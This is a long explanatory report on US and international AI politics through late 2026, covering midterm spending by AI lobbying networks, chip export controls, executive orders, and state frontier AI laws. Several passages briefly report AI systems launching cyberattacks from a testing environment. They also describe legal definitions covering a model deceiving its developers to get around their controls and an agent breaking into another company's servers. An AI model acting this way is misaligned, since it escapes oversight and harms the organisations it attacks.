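NDTV Profit reported the spending and the results while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Scripps News found in federal records that Leading the Future had raised $125 million. One of Public First's committees had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

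The networks' main fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's frontier AI law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June and lost. Leading the Future could tell other politicians that Bores lost because he had regulated AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks the purpose was to intimidate them. But Public First, which backed Bores, spent almost twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did. One primary can't show how much either side's advertisements mattered.

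Winning may have hurt Leading the Future badly. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned gift of another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The defeat also mobilised AI safety advocates. Politicians could have learned from the race either that the industry will spend millions against them or that accepting its help is becoming embarrassing.

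Two other candidates who had worked on state AI laws won House seats after receiving help from Public First, and both will take office in January. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was practically certain to win. The victory of Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's, is more interesting because a Republican had won his district in 2024 and he made his record on AI central to his campaign. But he was a Democrat running in a swing district in a very good year for his party.

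Leading the Future's record looks excellent because it put most of its money behind candidates who already expected to win. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

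The money wasn't necessarily wasted, because a safe winner still votes on bills and may be more willing to meet a group that helped her. But that help doesn't guarantee she will take the group's side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who will be Florida's next governor, and he later came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

### Whether the result is a mandate

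Democrats quickly claimed that voters had told them to act. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House, called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake and said that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote both men in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

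The two AI networks' results give them little support. Leading the Future mostly backed likely winners, and Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Voters in November therefore seldom had to choose between a candidate Public First supported and one Leading the Future supported. The clearest contests between the networks were in primaries, where far fewer people vote.

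Democrats also gained almost everywhere. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, and they lost nearly every statewide race. That was a defeat for a technology billionaire, but voters had many reasons to be angry with Trump's party in 2026. Graham's loss in South Carolina is consistent with the claim that the AI industry's support harms a candidate, but it is equally consistent with a national swing large enough to defeat a weak senator regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

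Some Democrats campaigned hard on data centres and won. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governor's race after calling Abbott's permit freeze a freeze "in name only", and Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat in Ohio from a Republican who had voted for tax breaks for data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. However, figures cited by Reason show that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to attack. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the issue. For the same reason, the victories of Hinojosa and Brown don't show that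 the issue helped them.

Surveys support the Democrats' claim a little better. In the August survey, 48% of those who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents leaned towards Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But someone who had already decided to vote for Hinojosa might have adopted her view of data centres afterwards. A Hart Research survey also gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. Climate Power, a group that opposes Republicans on energy, publicised that result, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

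Even if anger at data centres elected some Democrats, that doesn't show that voters want particular rules for frontier models. Asked to explain their views in the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. More than 800 community groups are fighting data centres across the United States, but *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that none of them is protesting against AI in the abstract.

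The two subjects are partly connected. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose a local data centre. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. He evidently expected his supporters to understand the reference.

The elections produced a public mandate on data centres. Local measures against them passed almost everywhere, and several Republicans had changed their positions because they feared voters. On frontier AI, officials can cite widespread unease and a few winning candidates who campaigned on the subject. That may be enough to get a hearing in Congress, but it probably won't deter a Republican senator who wants to vote against an audit requirement.

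### What can still pass quietly

In his ChinaTalk interview in August, Leicht predicted that politicians would wait for the midterms, study the polling and then conclude that they couldn't face another election having done nothing about AI. The first part seems right. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, and its incoming leaders have so far mostly made promises and argued over which committees should handle AI. Days after the vote, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which suggests he still wants them built at home despite the result.

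Even after the landslide, Democrats need Republican votes to pass a bill. They need four Republican senators to end debate and, if Trump vetoes the bill, 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House to override the veto. Markey's subpoenas are easier because a committee can issue them without sixty votes or the president's signature. Democrats may therefore start with investigations, which attract attention and could prompt Republicans to defend the companies.

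Bazelon and Yglesias cite David Mayhew's finding that, from 1946 to 2002, Congress passed as much legislation under divided government as when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Some AI questions still look suitable for a bipartisan bargain. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Few voters will hear of it, and neither party gains from opposing it. Technical standards for testing and the budget of the office that does it are similar.

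Data centres and preemption are no longer in this group. Trump has championed preemption, and many Democrats have promised to resist it. Jobs could soon leave the group too. Leicht thinks a few concentrated layoffs would be enough, because Democrats and populist Republicans both have speeches ready that would fit them.

It is less clear whether frontier safety will divide the parties. The summer's AI break-ins made the issue much better known, and Trump now has an accord and a task force, so Lee's research would predict more disagreement between the parties. Democrats may reject anything that looks like Trump's policy, and Republicans may treat a stricter law as criticism of him. But a Republican could also vote to make companies keep their promises to Trump and present the vote as loyalty to him. In August, Leicht wasn't sure whether the alarm about cyberattacks, the populist anger and the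 rapid adoption of AI would merge into one political story or fade separately. If they stay separate, a narrow bill on testing or incident reports could still pass while the parties fight about electricity prices.

A bill passed without broad public attention would have to be one the companies can tolerate. The toxic chemicals law passed after business had accepted it, and the Secret Congress seldom defeats a rich industry determined to fight. A few well-placed members can stop an obscure bill without voters asking why. Safety advocates could probably get Maloy's kind of evaluation passed quietly, especially with Anthropic's help. A rule that let the government delay a model's release would meet much stronger resistance, and without public attention, voters wouldn't see who opposed it.

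## What quiet AI policymaking has achieved and how long it lasted

In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Few voters had asked for this, and ChatGPT was still nearly two months from release. The chip controls are the strongest case for quiet work on AI policy, because officials and experts imposed a costly rule on a rich company without a public campaign. Three years later, Nvidia's chief executive persuaded a new president to loosen the controls, also without a public campaign.

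Most other AI measures that people credit to quiet work came after the alarm of 2023 or the incidents of 2026, so it is harder to tell what the quiet work achieved by itself.

| Measure | Public attention beforehand | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Little about AI, a good deal about China | In force, after several changes in both directions |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | High | Gone, except for a testing institute that grew out of it |
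| British AI institute, November 2023 | High | At work under a new name |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | High at the start, low when experts wrote the questions | Voluntary reports, now in a second version |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | High during the making of the AI Act, low during the drafting of the code | In use, with fines possible under the Act |
| US order on frontier models, June 2026 | Some, mainly among banks and security officials | In force, with important details unpublished |
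| White House accord, September 2026 | High | A voluntary promise by six companies |

### The experts behind the chip controls

Donald Trump's first administration had already extended such controls to goods made abroad. In 2019 it barred companies from supplying American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence, but suppliers kept selling Huawei goods they had made outside the United States. In 2020 the administration therefore used the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere if American technology helped to make them. This allowed it to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from supplying Huawei.

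Analysts outside the government saw that the same rule could keep AI chips from all of China. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the two most influential groups were the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its director, Jason Matheny, and its researchers Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan joined Joe Biden's administration, as did Chris McGuire from the commission. They began turning their reports into policy during the transition, and Biden approved the controls by early 2022.

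He then waited for Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies also make chipmaking machines, to join. But Nvidia was about to start full production of its new H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. The experts already had a proposal ready in August, when the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan and China fired missiles into the sea around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the reaction created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way.

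Under the rule, anyone who wanted to send a covered chip to China, or a computer containing one, needed a licence, which officials would deny by default. The foreign direct product rule extended this to chips made abroad. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department in charge of exports, explains in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it avoided a legal route that would have required public comment first because it considered the matter urgent. Parts of the rule took effect on 7 October, and the public could comment until 12 December. The rule surprised Nvidia, which had no draft to lobby against.

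The network got the strong rule it wanted within two years, against the wishes of a much richer company. But it had some advantages that a group worried about superintelligence would lack. Both parties already wanted to be tough on China, and Republicans in Congress complained that Biden hadn't gone far enough. The official reasons for the rule were nuclear weapons, military planning and surveillance, not the risk of losing control of AI. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan in 2025, doubts even the military reasons and thinks the real aim was economic competition. The experts only had to persuade officials that China shouldn't have the best AI, not that AI was dangerous in itself.

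### Keeping up with the chipmakers

A chip fell under the 2022 rule only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia cut the data speed of its A100 chip from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result to China as the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes such workarounds to a reliance on static criteria.

The bureau took a year to close this gap, with a revised rule in October 2023 that banned the A800. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and three other agencies overruled it. Policy wins like this need constant maintenance, so the people who won them have to stay in their jobs or train successors.

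Companies also did better when they acted like the useful assistant Charbel-Raphael describes. The three big American makers of chip equipment cooperated with officials up to a point, persuaded many of them to write narrow, targeted rules, and kept doing a great deal of business in China. By contrast, Nvidia's representatives told officials in private meetings that their critics were dumb or uninformed, according to five people who spoke to The Wire China. A former Commerce official thought Nvidia might have influenced where the limits were set if it hadn't opposed having any. Nvidia's Chinese revenue still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%.

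### How Nvidia got the controls loosened

When Trump returned to office in 2025, the network lost most of its posts in government. He fired the National Security Council's director for technology, and the administration later closed the whole directorate. The Bureau of Industry and Security lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff. One former official compared the result to running nuclear non-proliferation policy without physicists.

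With so few specialists left, Jensen Huang could take Nvidia's case directly to the president. Trump's administration had banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but reversed the ban in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. Two analysts noticed that Trump called the chip "obsolete", much as Nvidia did in private. Phenomenal World (2025) also credits Huang's personal lobbying for the reversal, and says that security experts, including former officials from Trump's first administration, protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

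In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, a much bigger concession because Nvidia had not weakened the chip for that market. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on Chinese shipments at half of what American customers received. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

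Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the bureau still approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD asked to sell. One approved buyer was Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company a year earlier. China's government then held up many of the chips because it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

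### The scandal of November 2026

Huang resigned on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia then told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, but gave no reason. It reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned.

Four days after the resignation, the Commerce Department closed another gap. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules on physical exports did not prevent. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that many lawmakers had long complained about this. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre will supply a company from China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing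 performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips by Nvidia's published figures. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Officials could hardly have written such a technical rule in four days, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its contents.

Congress also moved towards tighter chip controls. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put three similar measures into the next package. These would give Congress a role in licensing decisions, require location checks on some chips, and restrict sales of chipmaking machines. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal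 has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the think-tank scholar Darrell West says Trump wants the military spending too much to veto the package. Congress has not yet passed it, and unfinished bills expire on 3 January, according to VOA's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

These bills had support before the scandal. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a House committee approved the licensing bill by 42 votes to two in January. But the bill still hadn't reached a final vote, and a televised hearing with Huang made it much harder to remove the measures quietly. The bill, called the AI Overwatch Act, is also weaker than its name suggests. Congress would get 30 days' notice of certain licences and could block one only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

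The licence requirement has lasted four years under two presidents, though the list of permitted chips has changed repeatedly. Biden's officials based it on powers Congress had already granted, and a former Commerce official said they "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Because the rule didn't need a vote in Congress, they could act quickly, and Trump's officials could relax it just as quickly.

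### An order and an institute from 2023

In 2023, the American and British governments both acted on AI without needing a vote in the legislature. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Two days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, opened the Bletchley summit, where his government launched its AI Safety Institute.

Public alarm seems to have changed the purpose of the British project. In April 2023 Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt the new AI models. By the summer the taskforce was recruiting people to test them for dangers. Its chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, had recently published a long newspaper essay calling for the race towards "God-like AI" to slow down. That essay, written from outside government, may have helped him get the job.

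In Washington, the alarm probably affected the timing of Biden's executive order more than its contents. Ben Buchanan, one of the people behind the chip controls, helped write it as Biden's adviser on AI. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a larger amount than anyone was known to have used, to tell the government and share its safety test results. It also covered discrimination, workers' rights and immigration. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule on reporting.

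Britain also changed governments, in July 2024, but Labour kept the institute. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and none on bias or free speech. It has since outlasted another prime minister. It also appears to still have access to the most capable models, since Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's testing environment.

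The institute may have survived partly because its testing was voluntary, so companies had no reason to lobby a new government to close it. Neither main party had campaigned against it. Biden's order imposed a legal duty, and the other party wanted to defeat the president who had issued it. Demanding rules can also survive a change of government, as the chip controls did, but those had support in both parties.

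Part of Biden's policy also survived in the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to carry out parts of the order. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Leicht describes its later return to influence as a recovery from "what seemed like a deathbed", and thinks officials went back to it because its staff were good at their work. A new president can cancel an order quickly, but he has a reason to keep the staff who know how to test dangerous models if he needs that testing done.

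### Writing the European and G7 codes

The EU's code of practice depends on an earlier public fight. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no section on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament pressed for one, and in December 2023 Parliament won binding rules, although the French, German and Italian governments had asked for self-regulation. The Act left the details to a code, which independent experts wrote. The Commission invited about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society to comment on drafts. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned publicly about human extinction from AI, chaired one of the groups that worked on safety.

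An early draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research among the risks developers would have to assess. The final code of July 2025 lists four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign must also describe their safety methods to the AI Office, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. People who worry about catastrophe therefore got most of what they wanted, while people who worry about discrimination did worse. It isn't clear who was responsible for either result. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the large developers had their own workshops with the chairs, but those developers hadn't asked for a chapter on loss of control.

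The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission can now fine those that don't. This legal backing makes the code the most solid product of quiet drafting apart from the chip controls. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, suggests that Congress start from the disclosure rules in the European code and in California's SB 53, because agreed templates already exist.

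The G7's Hiroshima code, which the group's leaders began in May 2023 and published on the day Biden signed his order, has no comparable backing. CeSIA's questions for the reporting scheme were a real addition, and Charbel-Raphael points out that anyone can check the text. One of his readers, who works on AI policy in France, still doubted that CeSIA had caused the results for which it claims partial credit. Even if Charbel-Raphael is right about the cause, the addition was small, and it has lasted partly because it puts so little burden on companies.

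### Trump's deals with AI companies

Trump's administration has intervened in AI companies' decisions more directly than Biden's did, and has published less about how it does so. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes voluntary schemes and interventions in individual companies, with few written standards.

The June order, number 14409, lets the government see certain frontier models up to four weeks before their release. The National Security Agency is to define which models count. Leicht reports that the White House later refused to publish its framework for deciding who may use the most capable models. Companies take part voluntarily, but he thinks none would now dare release such a model without asking. The administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models. When officials felt left out of the decision on Fable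 5, they imposed export controls that took it off the market. They relented only after Anthropic spent weeks demonstrating the software that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

These are large effects for a policy with no statute behind it. A law that OpenAI proposed in the same week as the order would have been gentler in one respect. Fatima Khan explains that it would have made a CAISI test compulsory before release, but CAISI couldn't have blocked a model, and a developer could have released its model if the agency missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed soon afterwards that the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

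The June order was mostly quiet policy made in response to an alarming event, since the pressure after Mythos came from banks and security officials rather than voters. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, fought an earlier version, and many people on social media supported him. According to Leicht, he won only a short delay and a shorter review period, because the models' capabilities frightened the officials who made the decision.

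Trump's September accord owes much more to publicity. By then newspapers had covered the attack on Hugging Face and several other incidents, and the midterms were five weeks away. But the accord was weaker than the June review, at least on paper. A company risks embarrassment if it breaks the accord, whereas ignoring the review could be expected to bring the treatment Anthropic got.

People who wanted officials to take frontier AI seriously without waiting for voters may see this as a success. Leicht welcomes some of it, but he fears that advisers outside the government will soon be shut out as thoroughly as the public. Once the list of dangerous models is secret, an expert without security clearance can't tell officials that they have chosen the wrong ones. He wants Congress to pass a modest law soon and to give independent evaluators a formal role. He also expects restrictions to accumulate,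 since officials often retreat from their first overreaction but usually keep part of it. These arrangements have lasted only a few months under one president, which is too short a time to call any of them durable.

### Quiet policymaking without elections in China

China's officials also rely on experts and companies to write AI rules, although they don't have to win competitive elections. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI, which produces text and images. The draft required developers to ensure that their training data was accurate and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. Chinese academics and companies objected that this was impractical. In July, seven agencies issued the final version, in which they asked developers to take "effective measures" to improve their data, dropped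 the deadline, and exempted models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

Chinese regulators have no votes to win, unlike the politicians in Culpepper's theory, but they too need technical help, and their colleagues in economic ministries want the industry to grow. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced the phrase "deep synthesis", which Chinese rules use for deepfakes and similar content, to Tencent, a technology company that wanted a less sinister term. Safety experts can also influence regulators by offering technical help. In September 2024, without any public campaign for it, a Chinese standards committee published a voluntary framework that listed loss of human control among the risks of AI.

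So officials need experts with or without democracy, and advisers who have a draft ready have an advantage in either system. But influence ends differently in China. No opposition party there can promise to repeal a rule and then win office, as Trump did with Biden's order. China's priorities can still change abruptly if its leaders change their minds. But an adviser whose proposal they reject has no rival party to take it to, and no legislature will publish the government's licensing data, as a US House committee did with the chip approvals in November.

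Public attention has sometimes changed Chinese policy without elections. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article spread widely, and the rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 included a clause on workers' pay, hours and orders. Chinese leaders care about public anger because it can threaten stability. They can also limit that anger, since the regulator that writes the AI rules decides what people may read online.

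## AI laws passed and blocked in public view

Since 2024, state legislators have made most American law on frontier AI while companies, actors and members of Congress argued about it in public. Unlike Chinese officials, these legislators can't end an argument about AI when it draws too much attention.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

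The bill attracted unusually many well-known supporters and opponents for state legislation. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, along with Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than a hundred employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, opposed it. Opponents warned that it would hurt start-ups and drive developers of freely available models out of the state.

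Meanwhile, Anthropic sent Wiener a list of amendments to the bill and got several of them, including the removal of a planned state agency and limits on the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, although a smaller model in a risky setting might be more dangerous.

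On the same day, Newsom announced that a group of academics would advise him on what to do instead. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written against the bill. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Wiener had begun the year with a small bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. He added transparency rules similar to those in the report, then dropped a plan for outside audits before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

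Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the current requirements of California's law, which differ sharply from those in SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed, if the developer publishes the required reports |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
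| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest fine | A share of the model's computing cost, if it caused harm | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 required much less of AI companies than SB 1047 did, which probably explains its easier passage better than the lower publicity does. People who prefer quiet work can say that publicity sank SB 1047, since fewer celebrities argued about SB 53 and it became law. The publicity brought in opponents with no direct stake in SB 1047 and turned a question about liability into a test of whether Newsom supported California's richest industry. But Wiener's allies couldn't have kept the fight quiet in 2024, because companies facing audits and lawsuits would have read the bill even if no actors had written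 letters about it. Soares would add that even SB 1047 required too little to match the danger.

Public attention may also have made SB 53 possible. Newsom appointed experts to work on a replacement for SB 1047 the day he vetoed it, which governors don't usually do for an obscure bill. He seems to have expected the demand to return, and his experts then gave Wiener proposals that Newsom could hardly call reckless. The dates fit this account well, though Newsom had ordered studies of generative AI in 2023 and might have wanted another report anyway. If this account is right, public pressure kept frontier AI on the agenda while academics and companies had most of the influence over the wording. Under the resulting law, a developer that ignores a danger can face public embarrassment but can still release its model.

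### New York's rewrite after the vote

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the bill's Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" The bill banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

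Six months of private bargaining followed that vote. New York lawmakers customarily hold a bill back until the governor asks for it. She can then negotiate changes, called "chapter amendments", with the sponsors and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. She signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass the agreed changes the next year. In December, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act unchanged.

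Hochul had already proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she and the bill's sponsors reached a stalemate before the sponsors won back some of their provisions. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough. She signed the original on 19 December and the rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

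Those talks removed several important protections, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the duty to publish a safety plan before release. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The main duties now apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whereas the legislature had based the threshold on computing spending. City & State New York points out that some well-funded developers earn very little and that Chinese developers tend to have lower revenue.

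The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe one has happened. They also got a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with power to write further rules. Cooley notes that large developers must tell this office who owns them and help pay its costs. With its own money and rule-making power, the office may be able to ask for more later without another fight in the legislature.

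An early draft on the New York State Senate's website also required annual outside audits and gave whistleblowers special protections, but the final law does neither. Cooley lists both among the provisions removed in 2026. But the legislature amended the draft before its June vote, so legislators may have cut them themselves.

The argument over whether the reporting deadline should be 72 hours or 15 days also drew attention away from what counts as an incident. In the early draft, a model acting without a user's request could count if its behavior gave clear evidence of a raised risk of critical harm. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside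 a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody might therefore not trigger the 72-hour deadline.

Hochul told the public that New York was "setting the national standard", and few voters could have known how much of the text came from California. Leicht expects this from public pressure, because a politician can satisfy a general wish for regulation while somebody else decides what the regulation does. The vote still helped the sponsors, who had a passed bill and could refuse Hochul's copy of SB 53. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, said the result proved that AI laws could go further than California's.

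### Illinois gets the audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker promised that day to sign it, as Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law builds on those of California and New York, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

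SB 315 also contains the annual outside audit that Wiener had given up. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A compliance audit can show that a company followed its own safety plan, but the plan itself might be poor. The audits don't begin until January 2028, a year after the whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

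The largest developers' change of position probably contributed to this success. The attack on Hugging Face can't have, since it came after the signing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, praised all three state measures and recommended annual audits nationwide. Two years earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that the company was taking its broader economic proposals to the states because they had a better chance there. He said politicians "will move very quickly if they see voter sentiment on it".

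Pritzker gave a less favorable account of the industry. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president should have passed such a law but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. Both accounts can be true, because a company that expects some regulation may prefer three similar state laws to 50 different ones, and may prefer a single federal law to either.

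### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

All three state laws depended on the outcome of a fight in Washington. In May 2025 the US House passed, by one vote, a huge budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban was an attempt at quiet politics by people who wanted less regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had.

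The clause became widely known before the Senate voted. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, followed by 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians also objected. On the right, the broadcaster Steve Bannon campaigned against the clause, and Senator Josh Hawley opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn had a local reason to oppose it, because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law protecting singers from AI copies of their voices.

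On 29 June, Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. Her allies hated the compromise, and she abandoned it the next day. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the whole clause, with Cruz voting for removal.

His vote shows why the 99 to 1 count overstates the strength of the opposition. Once the clause was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to vote for it. The two sides had really been competing for the votes of a handful of Republicans, above all Blackburn.

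Leicht credits public support for AI regulation, which he says reached senators through Bannon and Blackburn and convinced them because it looked genuine. He adds that PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. He seems right about the organisers, but he leaves out the governors and attorneys general, who were defending their own powers. A Republican senator would have listened to her state's Republican governor even if no voter had called. Public anger and officials' self-interest favoured the same outcome, so the vote can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

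### The later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, planning to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December 2025. Days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up the task force to challenge state laws and threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

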